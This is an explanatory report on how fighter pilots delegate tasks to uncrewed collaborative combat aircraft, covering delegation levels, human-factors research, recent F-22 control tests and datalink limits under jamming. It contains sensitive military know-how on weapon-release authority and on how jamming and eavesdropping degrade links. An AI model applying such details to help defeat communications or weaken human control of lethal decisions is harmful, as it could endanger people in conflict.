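# Task delegation from fighter pilots to uncrewed wingmen over limited datalinks

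## The crewed lead, the uncrewed wingmen and the decisions between them

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies with a crewed fighter, the crewed lead, and takes tasks from its pilot. Air forces used to call it a "loyal wingman", and "uncrewed wingman" means the same thing. The pilot sends tasks over a datalink, a radio connection that carries digital messages between aircraft, and software aboard the CCA works out the manoeuvres and sensor use each task needs. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), lists air-to-air combat, attacks on ground targets, electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving enemy radars and radios), targeting and reconnaissance as possible missions.

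The first argument for building them is cost. The US Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because fighters cost so much to develop, buy and fly, while China has built long-range missiles and air defences that threaten the remaining fighters. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, put the price of a CCA at roughly a third of a crewed fighter's. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials also expect to save on upkeep because pilots would train with CCAs in simulation and the airframes would fly less. Because CCAs are cheaper and carry no crew, they can take riskier jobs. They also give the enemy more targets to consider. General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force's chief of staff, argued in 2023 that an opponent would have to wonder about each extra aircraft and whether to use a weapon on it.

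All of this counts aircraft but not the pilot's attention, which does not grow with the fleet. A CCA that needed constant steering could easily hinder the crewed lead more than it helped.

Remotely piloted drones need constant steering. A ground crew flies the MQ-9 Reaper, for example, and operates its sensors, usually over a satellite link. *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (Anderson, 2025), an article for NATO's air power centre, describes a newer class of aircraft, including CCAs, that can carry out human commands without continuous control. People still command these aircraft, but far less often, by giving them specific orders or general objectives.

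A missile needs no continuous control either. Someone picks its target or search area at launch or shortly before, and it does not come back. A CCA carries missiles, can take a new task in flight and lands to fly again. The US Air Force plans separately for CCAs, Reaper-type drones and cruise missiles. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026), it wants to eventually replace the Reaper with a different, more affordable drone, and it wants tens of thousands of low-cost cruise missiles to overwhelm air defences by number.

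### The US programme in late 2026

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury, whose prototypes carry a Y prefix. The contracts provide for at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force keeps the price secret but says it meets or beats the goal of a third of the price of an F-35, or roughly $30 million. A YFQ-42A had crashed shortly after take-off in April, and test flights of that type stopped for about six weeks before resuming with a software fix. The official in charge said the crash played no part in the decision to hire two firms. In late July Anduril's factory in Ohio produced its first aircraft, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production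 line for US CCA program*.

The planned numbers have grown quickly. In March 2026 the Air Force was still reviewing an older figure of 100 CCAs by 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'*. In September the Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, announced that at least 500 would be in service by 2032. The long-term aim is about 1,000, which Kendall calculated by assuming two CCAs for each of 500 advanced fighters. If the June contracts yield little more than their 150 by 2030, the Air Force will need about 350 more in roughly two years, so the 2032 figure depends heavily on orders it has yet to place.

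No CCA is in operational service yet. The current goal for the first ones is the end of the decade, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. F-22 Raptor pilots will be the first to control them from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47. In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew alongside both CCA types without controlling them. An F-22 pilot first directed a YFQ-44A in early October, as D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*.

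Other countries are developing similar aircraft. Anderson names two European groups, one of Britain and Italy with Japan, and the other of France, Germany and Spain. Anderson also cites work in Australia, China, Russia, Turkey, Sweden and South Korea.

### Flying the aircraft and running the mission

Two layers of software replace the pilot in a CCA. Flight-control software keeps the jet stable and holds its height and speed. Mission autonomy turns a task into manoeuvres and sensor use. If the pilot of the crewed lead orders a CCA to patrol a stretch of airspace, mission autonomy sets the route, the turning points and where the radar points, and the flight-control software works the throttle and control surfaces to fly the route. General Atomics keeps the layers apart on its prototypes, which take off and land with separate flight software, as The Aviationist reported in *U.S. Air Force Integrates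 Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026).

Delegation mostly concerns mission autonomy, since an aircraft can fly flawlessly and still patrol the wrong place. Skill at manoeuvring does not show that software can make mission decisions either. In May 2024 Kendall sat in the front seat of a modified F-16 while software flew it through mock dogfights against a piloted fighter, which Anderson treats as a sign of a wider shift in air combat. It was an impressive test of close-range flying, but the software faced a single known opponent and so did not have to choose a target.

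The US Air Force buys mission autonomy apart from the aircraft, an approach it calls "software sold separately". This is possible because every supplier has to comply with a shared, government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) presents A-GRA as a universal standard for mission autonomy that keeps the service from depending on one vendor. In outline, A-GRA sets how the mission software and the aircraft exchange commands and data, so a company that writes to the standard should not have to rewrite its program for each airframe.

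Evidence from early 2026 supports part of that promise. Collins Aerospace's package, Sidekick, ran on a YFQ-42A for more than four hours and carried out commands an operator sent from a ground console, according to The Aviationist. Engineers had meanwhile put Shield AI's package, Hivemind, on the YFQ-44A. Two firms' software therefore met one standard on two airframes, but each package was on a different airframe. Moving the same package between the jets would be a stricter test.

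Nobody yet knows whose software the first operational CCAs will use. Six companies hold places in the Air Force's supplier pool, and three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) won awards to speed up their work. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service plans to pick a primary provider by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives operators a combat capability that fits their needs and feedback. Shield AI has said that its Hivemind software can steer a YFQ-44 around no-fly zones and complete missions without direct human intervention, though this is the company's own account. The Air Force will decide separately what the software may do with a live missile, a question that comes up at particular moments in a fight.

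### One engagement, step by step

In Anderson's short example of such a fight, a reconnaissance drone inside defended airspace finds a target and notifies the pilot of a crewed fighter, who sends a new task to a nearby CCA, perhaps to attack the target or to suppress the air defences. The pilot sends only one message, but a person or machine has to make several separate decisions between the alert and the strike. These decisions are easier to see in air-to-air combat.

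Suppose an F-22 leads two CCAs, which fly well ahead of it, and four unknown aircraft approach from beyond visual range. The pilot knows about them only from sensors.

Software handles detection, picking a radar echo or a spot of heat in infrared sensor data out of the background. Before that, a person chooses where to send the aircraft and whether to switch on its radar, since transmitting reveals the radar's position. The pilot might have one CCA transmit while the F-22 stays silent, or mission autonomy might make that choice within limits the pilot has set.

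Next, software joins successive detections into a track, a running estimate of where one object is and where it is heading. Three aircraft that watch the same four objects from different angles can produce twelve tracks, and the software has to work out which tracks belong to the same object. This is also a job for software because a pilot could question a track but could hardly build one by hand at this speed. Errors at this step carry into later decisions. For example, two aircraft in close formation may appear as one symbol on the pilot's display, so the pilot cannot select them as separate targets.

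Identification is harder to delegate. Military aircraft can query one another with coded radio signals that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but silence could mean an enemy, a neutral aircraft or a friend with a broken transponder. Software can add other evidence, such as the type of radar the unknown aircraft is using, and propose a label with a probability. How much evidence is enough depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may attack. The pilot, or a controller on the ground or in a radar aircraft, could declare the aircraft hostile. A machine could also do this if commanders were willing to set a numerical threshold. Anderson points out that NATO's rules already include measurable limits that would suit software, such as geographic safe zones, lists of sensitive targets and safe distances. These would help a machine rule out forbidden attacks,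 but would not help it much in identifying aircraft.

Once all four tracks count as hostile, choosing the target means deciding which of them to attack and in what order. The possible divisions of labour differ most at this step. The pilot can pick each aircraft individually, or authorise the four as an approved target group and let the CCAs decide which CCA attacks which aircraft. Or a commander can authorise, before the flight, an attack on any hostile aircraft inside a given area. The software then finds the aircraft that fit the description, including some that nobody had seen when the order was given. A person has authorised the attack in all three cases, but whether a person has chosen the target is open to dispute, and how US weapons policy applies depends partly on the answer.

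Assigning a shooter seems more routine than choosing a target. Software can compare each aircraft's distance, angle, fuel and remaining missiles, and recalculate at once when a target turns away. A pilot could do this for two CCAs, but would find it much harder at the upper end of the proposed ratios, which run from three to eight per fighter. However, the two decisions are clearly separate only when there are enough weapons for every target. If the two CCAs have three missiles between them and no others are available, whoever assigns the missiles also decides which of the four hostile aircraft escapes attack, unless the pilot has ranked them beforehand.

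Weapon release comes last. The pilot can order the shot. The CCA can propose it and wait for the pilot's approval (approval before action), or announce it and fire unless the pilot stops it in time (action unless vetoed). It can also fire without further messages, on authority the pilot gave minutes earlier. After launch, the missile steers itself, often using updates from an aircraft behind it and then its own seeker, and there is little chance to reverse the decision.

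According to Anderson, most of the literature has the uncrewed aircraft make non-lethal decisions while a "human on the loop" authorises any attack. But many writers use that phrase for a supervisor who watches and can step in, which is closer to a veto than an authorisation. If the pilot is busy and does not respond, an aircraft that needs approval holds its missile, while one that may act unless vetoed fires it.

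A pilot directing CCAs must also fly a fighter, possibly under fire. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators in real time. With CCAs, he said, data from many sensors would converge on the one person responsible for "lethal decisions about where to point, what to shoot". In remarks that Trevithick reported, he warned that the service risks giving people more data than they can handle unless those decisions become simple and largely intuitive.

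How much choice over individual targets can a busy pilot actually exercise, whatever their formal authority? What do the uncrewed aircraft decide among themselves when contact with the pilot weakens or fails?

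## Kinds of task a pilot can delegate, and what flight tests have shown

How much a pilot decides depends first on the task the pilot delegates. "Fly to this point" and "keep the tanker safe" would both fit in one short message, but the second leaves far more decisions to mission autonomy.

### What a complete task contains

A complete order for a CCA to watch a stretch of coast might be: "Look for aircraft crossing the coastline, inside a box 80 kilometres long, until 14:40. Stay out of range of the missile battery at the eastern end. Use the radar but no weapons. Report any unidentified aircraft at once, and report again when fuel falls to the reserve." This order includes a goal, a place, a time limit, a constraint, permitted means and conditions for reporting back. If any of these is missing, the CCA has to infer it or request it from the pilot.

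Constraints and permitted means differ in what happens when the pilot leaves them out. A constraint rules something out, such as flying near the missile battery, and if the pilot forgets to state one, the CCA might still find it in the mission plan it carries. A permission gives the CCA authority it would not otherwise have, so if the pilot does not mention weapons, the only safe reading is that the CCA may not use them.

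Human pilots can be brief over the radio in a fight, rather than recite six items, because they share a background. *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022) describes how the mission objective, rules of engagement, special instructions and pre-flight briefing keep a human wingman within acceptable bounds even when the radio fails. The same material lets a flight lead speak in short phrases when the radio works. A CCA needs it too, in a form that software can apply, so much of the work of delegating happens before takeoff.

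The parts of a task can also conflict. If an unidentified aircraft crosses the coast just outside the box, for example, the CCA must either leave the box to follow it or fail to meet the goal. A human wingman can usually guess whether the lead cares more about the limit or the goal, but the pilot, the mission planners or the programmers must have ranked them beforehand for software. The CCA could also report the conflict and let the pilot choose, if the link works and the pilot has time.

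Once the pilot has sent a task, how much attention it needs depends largely on when the CCA has to report back. A CCA that reports every radar contact leaves the pilot with much of the work, but one that reports only at the end might be failing for ten minutes before anyone notices.

### One escort mission at four levels

Pilots can delegate at four levels. A steering command gives a heading, a height, a speed or a point to fly to. A named behaviour is a routine that one aircraft can perform, such as a patrol. A play is a prepared procedure for several aircraft, which the pilot picks from a list. With a stated aim, the pilot specifies the result and the software plans how to achieve it.

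In a hypothetical mission, an F-22 and two CCAs, called One and Two, have to protect a tanker (an aircraft that refuels others in flight) as it flies 300 kilometres along a coast in 24 minutes. Hostile fighters may come from the north.

| Level | What the pilot has to send | What the software has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Steering command | "One, heading 350, height 9,000 metres", then each later turn and radar setting, separately for each CCA | How to fly the turn and hold the height |
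| Named behaviour | "One, patrol this box with radar on. Two, stay 20 kilometres behind the tanker." | Route, turning points, speed and where the radar points |
| Play | "Escort this tanker, threat from the north." | Which CCA takes which role, their spacing, and when to move to the next step |
| Stated aim | "Get the tanker to its refuelling area by 14:40. Stay out of neutral airspace. Ask me before firing." | The whole plan, including how closely to escort and what risks each CCA runs |

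With steering commands, the pilot always knows where each aircraft is going, because the pilot chose it, but has to keep sending messages. If each CCA needed a correction every two minutes, the pilot would send 24 corrections during the trip, while also working out in their head where two aircraft should be relative to a third.

Named behaviours cut the number of messages, but One's patrol box is stationary, while the tanker covers 100 kilometres in eight minutes. The pilot therefore has to keep moving the box, unless the software allows a patrol box fixed relative to another aircraft. The software also has no information about why One is patrolling, so if the tanker turned back, One would keep flying its circuit over empty sea.

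A play reflects some of the reason for the task, because its designers planned it for escorting. This one might put one CCA 60 kilometres north of the tanker with its radar on and keep the other close by with its radar off. The software assigns these roles based on each aircraft's position and fuel. Calling a play takes about as short a message as stating an aim, but a pilot who has rehearsed the play can predict much better what the aircraft will do.

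The differences between the levels are clearer when something goes wrong. Suppose two unidentified fighters approach from the north. A pilot using steering commands has to turn both CCAs personally. With named behaviours, One reports the fighters and continues its patrol until the pilot gives it another task. In the play, the forward CCA might turn to keep its radar on the fighters while the other moves between them and the tanker, because somebody wrote that response in advance. If the fighters came from the south instead, the play would put the forward CCA on the wrong side of the tanker, and the pilot would have to notice this and call another play or steer the aircraft directly.

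Given only the aim, the software could respond to fighters from either direction. It might also do something the pilot would never have ordered, such as sending both CCAs at the fighters and leaving the tanker alone for several minutes, or using one CCA as bait. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a CCA is worth compared with a small extra risk to the tanker, which the order did not specify. The pilot could add "never leave the tanker alone", but each such addition takes time to send and makes the order more like a play.

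The four levels don't determine who may fire. A pilot could steer a CCA turn by turn after authorising it to attack anything hostile in an area, or state a broad aim and still insist on approving every shot, as in the table. An announcement that a pilot gave a drone "high-level" commands therefore gives little information about how much choice over targets the pilot kept.

### Directive and descriptive control

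Penney, a former F-16 pilot, uses a simpler division into directive control, which tells the aircraft exactly what to do, and descriptive control, which states the desired result and leaves the method open. Penney treats them as two ends of a scale along which a commander moves as the situation changes. Steering commands are at the directive end, stated aims are at the descriptive end, and named behaviours and plays are in between. Even directive control is well above the level of remote piloting, since Penney excludes moving the CCA's control surfaces, setting its engine or managing its sensors.

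Delegation to uncrewed wingmen is modeled on how human pilots already fly together. Flight leads direct new wingmen closely because new wingmen often misread the situation and make poor decisions. This is hard work because the lead has to watch the wingman, imagine the view from the other cockpit and, in Penney's words, "essentially fly the mission for them". Leads use descriptive control with wingmen they trust, or when they are too busy for anything else. For example, a lead already committed to one fight might clear a wingman to investigate a possible new threat alone, within the briefed plan and the rules of engagement.

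A lead might let a wingman decide how to do a task because they trust it to get a good result. An overloaded lead might do the same without expecting a good result, because they can't manage anything better.

The main difficulty in Penney's account is that the situations in which a CCA most needs close direction also leave the pilot less able to give it. The CCA's software is most likely to misread new or confusing situations, which also take up the pilot's attention and so push the pilot towards descriptive control. The same event often causes both problems. In the escort mission, an attack from an unexpected side would make the play unsuitable and also force the F-22's pilot to evade a missile.

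Penney supports the claim about software with a warning from a joint Air Force and MIT programme that many machine-learning systems fail badly when their inputs or tasks differ from those in training. That was true in 2022, but AI has improved greatly since. Better software would make such failures rarer, but the argument requires only that some situations still confuse the software and the pilot at the same time. The argument would fail if the software became so reliable in unfamiliar situations that a distracted pilot's directions made matters worse, in which case the pilot should leave the CCA alone.

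Penney recommends that pilots be able to shift between the two kinds of control at any point in a mission. That is sensible, but on its own it does not help an overloaded pilot, who would be shifting towards the kind that takes more attention. Other suggestions in the report seem more useful for such a pilot. A CCA could send information unprompted, suggest a course of action or answer "unable" with a short reason, as human wingmen do, so that the pilot need not watch it constantly. Pilots should also know the software well enough to foresee what it will handle badly and step in before they are busy themselves.

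In one of Penney's examples, a flight lead whose wingman has strayed too far into enemy missile range can call "abort", and the wingman makes the hardest possible 180-degree turn with the afterburner lit. One word is enough because both pilots learned beforehand what it means. Directive control can thus take very little time when the response has been prepared in advance. A CCA could respond to a few commands of this sort, such as turn away, hold fire or return to the crewed lead, but they would mostly stop or withdraw an aircraft. A pilot who needed to redirect two CCAs around an unforeseen threat would still have to find the time to explain.

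Descriptive control has a drawback even when everything works. In an unnamed defence company's simulations, a swarm of autonomous aircraft bunched together on the way to its target and accepted losses on the outside so that the aircraft on the inside would get through. Penney cites this as an example of how a stated aim can produce solutions that people might not think of. For cheap aircraft, it may well be a good trade. But the swarm could do this only because its instructions left it free to sacrifice some of its aircraft, and a pilot who had not meant to allow that would find out during the attack.

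Penney argues mostly from experience and an analogy with human formations, and has no measurements of pilots directing CCAs. One clear weakness of the analogy is that a flight lead can judge a human wingman from shared training and months of flying together, and can hear strain or doubt over the radio. Pilots would need another way to tell when a CCA is about to go wrong, which is one reason Penney wants them involved in writing the software from the beginning.

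### Two research traditions: Playbook and task-based guidance

The play is older than the CCA. By around 2000, the human-factors researcher Christopher Miller and several colleagues were working on ways to give tasks to automated systems. Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman published the best-known version of the idea in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). They called their prototype Playbook, after the set of prepared moves a sports team learns. A coach or quarterback calls a move by name, and the players, who have practised it, adapt it to what the other side does.

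Miller and Parasuraman represented automation as a tree of tasks shared by the person and the machine, whereas engineers at the time often described it by a single level on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. The mission is at the top of the tree, with its tasks below it and the steps of each task below those. A person can delegate a whole branch, or specify one step and leave the rest to the machine. They can also require or forbid a particular method. Planning software then fills in what the person left open and checks that the resulting plan is feasible.

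In the escort mission, the pilot could call the play and add that Two must be the forward aircraft, perhaps because One has a faulty radar. The software would have to keep that choice and rearrange everything else around it. The four levels are therefore much more useful than four separate menus, since a pilot can stay at the level of the play for most of the mission and correct only the part that is wrong.

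Miller and Parasuraman also pointed out that, for a machine of given ability, a person who delegates more has less work but also less idea of what the machine will do next. A more capable machine eases this trade-off but does not remove it. They preferred "adaptable" automation, in which the person decides how much to delegate, to "adaptive" automation, in which the machine itself changes the division of work, for instance when it detects that the person is overloaded. Penney's difficulty is a good test of that preference, because adaptable automation gives an overloaded pilot one more decision to make, while under adaptive automation the CCA might take over part of the job without the pilot realising it.

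In early experiments published in 2005, Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues had volunteers supervise up to eight simulated robots playing capture the flag. The volunteers could use automated plays, steer robots from point to point, or do both. The results generally favoured having both available, which supports letting people move between levels of delegation. But the volunteers had no other task, whereas a pilot directing uncrewed wingmen must also fly a fighter. In the 2010s the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a larger system called IMPACT, in which one operator called plays for simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. The operator sat at a ground control station and, like the volunteers, was not flying an aircraft.

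The other tradition began with aircrew directing drones from the cockpit. Axel Schulte's group at the Bundeswehr University Munich, the German armed forces' university, developed "task-based guidance" from about 2010. Johann Uhrmann and Schulte described it in *Concept, Design and Evaluation of Cognitive Task-based UAV Guidance* (2012). The group first applied it to a transport helicopter whose crew sent several drones ahead to look at the route and the landing site. The crew gave each drone a list of tasks, much as a commander would give tasks to a subordinate. German military pilots tried the system in a simulator.

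Each drone carried an artificial cognitive unit, the researchers' name for software with its own model of the mission. The unit checked whether the list made sense and could fill in missing steps. If the crew ordered a drone to inspect a landing site but forgot the transit that had to come first, the drone could add it. The designers of a play would have included the transit in advance.

Playbook tends to have trouble with situations for which nobody wrote a play in advance, while task-based guidance tends to have trouble when its software wrongly infers what the crew meant. A forgotten transit is easy to infer, because any crew would want it. A missing radar sweep is harder, because the crew might have forgotten it or might have wanted the drone to stay silent.

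Felix Heilemann and Schulte moved the Munich work to single-seat fighters. Their *Interaction Concept for Mixed-Initiative Mission Planning on Multiple Delegation Levels in Multi-UCAV Fighter Missions* (2019) is the closest of these studies to the CCA. UCAV stands for uncrewed combat aerial vehicle, and "mixed-initiative" means that the pilot and the planning software can both propose changes to the plan. By then the two traditions had largely converged, since the Munich pilot could also choose how much to delegate at once.

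Flight tests in 2025 and 2026 used related ideas. The General Atomics release on the first F-22 test, quoted in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, refers to a "skills based unmanned autonomy ecosystem". A skill in this sense sounds much like a behaviour that the pilot can request by name. In a second F-22 test in early 2026, the pilot could send steering changes and whole tasks through Bashi, a cockpit interface from the software firm Autonodyne. This is a small part of what Miller and Parasuraman had in mind, but pilots have now used it in flight.

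### What F-22 pilots have told drones to do

Assigning a flight test to one of the four levels requires knowing which commands the pilot sent. Companies and air forces have announced that a pilot controlled a drone more readily than they have listed the commands.

The first test took place on 21 October 2025 over the Nevada Test and Training Range. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reported that an F-22 pilot directed one MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet that stands in for a CCA. The pilot used a tablet, which its makers doubt is a lasting solution for single-seat fighters. General Atomics paid for its work from its own research budget, and a company spokesperson said the flight was believed to be the first of its kind with an F-22.

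The only available description of the commands comes from Lockheed Martin (2025), the F-22's manufacturer, which said that the pilot commanded the drone "to execute a specific mission profile". This could equally mean that the pilot chose a behaviour in flight and set its place and duration, or that engineers loaded a complete flight plan beforehand and the pilot pressed a button to start it. General Atomics' spokesperson told TWZ that the drone flew "a hypothetical mission", so at least the combat was not real. The two companies also described their roles differently. General Atomics presented the flight as the latest in a series of demonstrations that it funded, and Lockheed Martin later announced that it had "led and orchestrated" the test.

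The flight showed more about the radio connection than about delegation. L3Harris, a defence electronics firm, supplied a software-defined radio for each aircraft, and an F-22 computing module designed to accept new software completed the path from the tablet to the drone. Commands travelled from a fighter's cockpit to another jet in flight, which everything since has required, but a system that can carry a start signal may not be able to carry an escort order with six parts.

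The second test is the best documented. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) describes a flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California in which an F-22 pilot directed one MQ-20 to perform tactical manoeuvres, adjust waypoints (the points that define its route), fly a combat air patrol and carry out "airborne threat engagement tasks". In a combat air patrol, an aircraft circles over an area, ready to intercept whatever enters it. The company published this account on 23 February but did not give the date of the flight.

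Waypoint changes are steering commands. The tactical manoeuvres could be steering too, or short named routines such as a defensive turn. The patrol is a quite demanding named behaviour, because the software has to choose turning points and keep the drone's sensors facing the likely threat. The threat engagement is harder to classify because the release lacks the detail to show who chose the target. If the pilot told the drone to intercept a particular aircraft, that was a named behaviour with a target attached, but the drone had considerably more discretion if it was free to choose among several.

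The release also mentions a "live engagement" between the two aircraft, with the F-22 as the command aircraft. In flight testing, "live" usually means that real aircraft were in the air, and the company does not mention a weapon, so the phrase does not show that the drone fired at anything. Military Times and The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) both describe the engagement as simulated, but they were reporting on the company's statement and are not independent evidence of what happened.

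David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft division, said the test showed that autonomy could use onboard sensors "to make independent decisions". That could describe a fairly low level of delegation, since a drone makes an independent decision whether it chooses where to turn on a patrol or picks a target. General Atomics also said that messages went both ways, which is more relevant to delegation because it means the MQ-20 could report back. Knowing what it reported, and whether the pilot could set the conditions, would help to show how closely the pilot had to watch the task.

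Testers then tried the same drone with another fighter. In May 2026 General Atomics announced a flight that teamed it with an F-35.

The October 2026 test replaced the stand-in with an actual CCA. An F-22 pilot issued "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A", according to the Air Force announcement that D'Urso quotes. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the drone's software interpreted the directives and carried them out in real time, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. All of this information comes from the Air Force, whose test units took part, along with the office that manages the F-22 and a branch responsible for CCA autonomy and teaming. The Air Force plans to use the data in further software integration and testing.

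Stassis's account does not include any of the directives. The words "high-level" and "interpreted" suggest that they were more than waypoints, since "patrol there" or "intercept that aircraft" needs interpretation and a heading does not. Still, the test may have gone no further than the one in February. The clear advance was the use of the YFQ-44A, the prototype of a jet that the Air Force is buying, instead of the MQ-20, which had been flying for years as a testbed for this kind of software.

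The F-22 pilot directed only one uncrewed aircraft in this flight. A play coordinates several, so none of the pilot's directives, however high-level, could have been a play. For the same reason, the Air Force's description of the pilot as an airborne "quarterback", the comparison on which Playbook is based, does not quite fit.

### Plays and stated aims

Uncrewed aircraft have performed some parts of a play without a fighter pilot calling it. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports, based on the company's claim, that several Air Force CCAs flew in formation under Shield AI's Hivemind software on 26 October 2026. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that they also used tactics for fighting other aircraft from beyond visual range, and it too credits the flying to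 Hivemind. For the flight to count as delegation by play, a person in a crewed fighter would have to start the whole sequence with one instruction and be able to change part of it on the way.

Hivemind had flown two aircraft at once before, in a US Navy test at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California in December 2025. According to Shield AI (2026), the aircraft were BQM-177As, small jets that the Navy normally uses as targets, and an August test on the same type had covered the control software and basic behaviours. Both CCA prototypes have also fired live missiles, which adds evidence about the aircraft but does not show a crewed lead delegating an attack.

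Outside the American programme, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing first developed for the Royal Australian Air Force, has gone further in one respect. It flew with an F-15EX fighter in Valiant Shield 26, a large exercise in the Pacific (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). This is weak evidence of delegation, because the American CCAs also flew beside fighters in the summer, and those fighters were not controlling them. The Ghost Bat's flight cannot count towards any of the four levels without a list of what, if anything, the F-15EX pilot sent.

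American CCAs are about to take part in Emerald Flag, an exercise that usually concentrates on networks and command systems, which makes it suitable for testing delegation among several aircraft. On 3 December 2026 the Air Force confirmed that some CCAs had left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for the exercise, and flight trackers followed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. There are no results yet.

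In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the unit preparing CCAs for service, described the plan, in which the drones would join older and newer crewed fighters in an offensive against enemy aircraft. The Air Force would also try a complete CCA "end-to-end chain" live for the first time. Bartlett expected the CCA part to be small. One technical question that Trevithick and Altman quote is whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works properly. Such a button suggests a named behaviour with a target attached, which the February test may already have included. With four drones in the air, the pilots might press the button for each one in turn or call one play for all of them. Outsiders will not be able to tell which if the Air Force publishes only the number of aircraft that took part.

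In publicly reported tests, fighter pilots have sent steering commands and named behaviours to one drone at a time, with any combat simulated. The February 2026 test is the only one whose published commands are specific enough to establish this. No announcement describes a fighter pilot calling a play for several CCAs, or stating an aim and leaving the plan to the software. The Air Force may have tried either in secret, and the October 2026 directives could conceivably have included an aim for a single aircraft, such as keeping an intruder out of an area by whatever manoeuvres the software chose. But the case for giving one pilot several CCAs relies on plays and aims, because steering commands and named behaviours both require a separate message for each aircraft.

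## What a limited datalink carries and what it leaves out

Every message between a pilot and a CCA crosses a radio link. A low data rate limits how many bits get through each second, and a long delay makes even a short message arrive late. The link can also drop out briefly, for example when an aircraft banks and its wing blocks the antenna. Range matters because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, and most links between aircraft also need a clear line of sight. Two aircraft at 9,000 metres can keep line of sight over the Earth's curve out to nearly 800 kilometres. If one of them descends to 300 metres, the limit falls to about 460 kilometres, and mountains can shorten it much further.

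An enemy can jam the link, or listen so well that the pilot chooses to stay silent. Ghashghai (2004), in *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations*, a RAND Corporation study, explains that a jammer floods the receiver with noise, while an eavesdropper tries to find the transmitter. Jamming can therefore break a link in only one direction. A CCA flying well ahead of the crewed lead is probably closer to the jammer, so it might stop receiving orders while its own reports still reach the pilot.

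Stealth aircraft often stay silent because a transmission can reveal an aircraft that radar would struggle to find. In Paone's *Center team works to connect new fighters, bomber*, an Air Force networking official says, "As soon as I talk, I give myself away." He was referring to voice radio, but data transmissions carry the same risk. Early F-22s could receive messages on Link 16, NATO's standard datalink, but not send them. A pilot who stops transmitting may likewise keep getting reports from the CCAs without being able to answer them.

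Most defences against jamming or detection make another problem worse. ADBR's *Advanced Data Links* points out that more power helps a signal get past a jammer but makes it easier to detect. Spreading a signal over a wide band of frequencies makes it harder to jam and detect, but lowers the data rate. Ghashghai describes a reconnaissance link that drops from 274 to 10 megabits per second under jamming, which gives each bit about 27 times as much energy.

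Short messages are harder to detect because an eavesdropper has less time to collect their energy. In one of Ghashghai's calculations, 10-millisecond messages had to be about 30 times stronger than 10-second ones for an enemy receiver to detect them. The study is old and considers only ground-based jammers and receivers, but the trade-off follows from physics. It favours brief orders over long transmissions of sensor data.

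### Four types of datalink

Link 16 is the only one of the four main types with detailed public figures.

| Link | Public data rate | Reach | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | About 27 to 108 kilobits per second on each channel, shared by its users | Line of sight, or further through relays | Many aircraft types have it, but its signal spreads widely |
| F-22 and F-35 stealth links | No official figure | Line of sight, along narrow beams | Hard to overhear, but each was built for one type of aircraft |
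| BANSHEE, on software-defined radios | None in accounts of the CCA trial | None in accounts of the CCA trial | Adaptable, but with no public record against jamming |
| Low-orbit satellite relay | None in accounts of the CCA trials | Beyond the horizon | Aircraft need no line of sight to each other, but they depend on the satellites |

Link 16 carries formatted messages that assign missions, designate targets, and report fuel and weapons. *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking*, a guidebook to military datalinks, says that Link 16 divides each second into 128 time slots and assigns every aircraft slots in which to transmit. A slot holds 3, 6 or 12 words of 70 bits each, which gives the range of data rates in the table. The 12-word slots leave out the repetition that helps a signal survive jamming.

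Slots also cause delay. In the most common arrangements, an aircraft has a slot every 3, 6 or 12 seconds, so it might have to wait several seconds to send an order. Network planners can give urgent messages more frequent slots, but this leaves fewer for other messages.

Link 16 has strong error correction. The guidebook reports that its coded data remain usable with up to half the bits wrong, whereas speech over the same link becomes hard to understand when more than about a tenth are wrong. A pilot could therefore still send a CCA an order after losing the voice channel.

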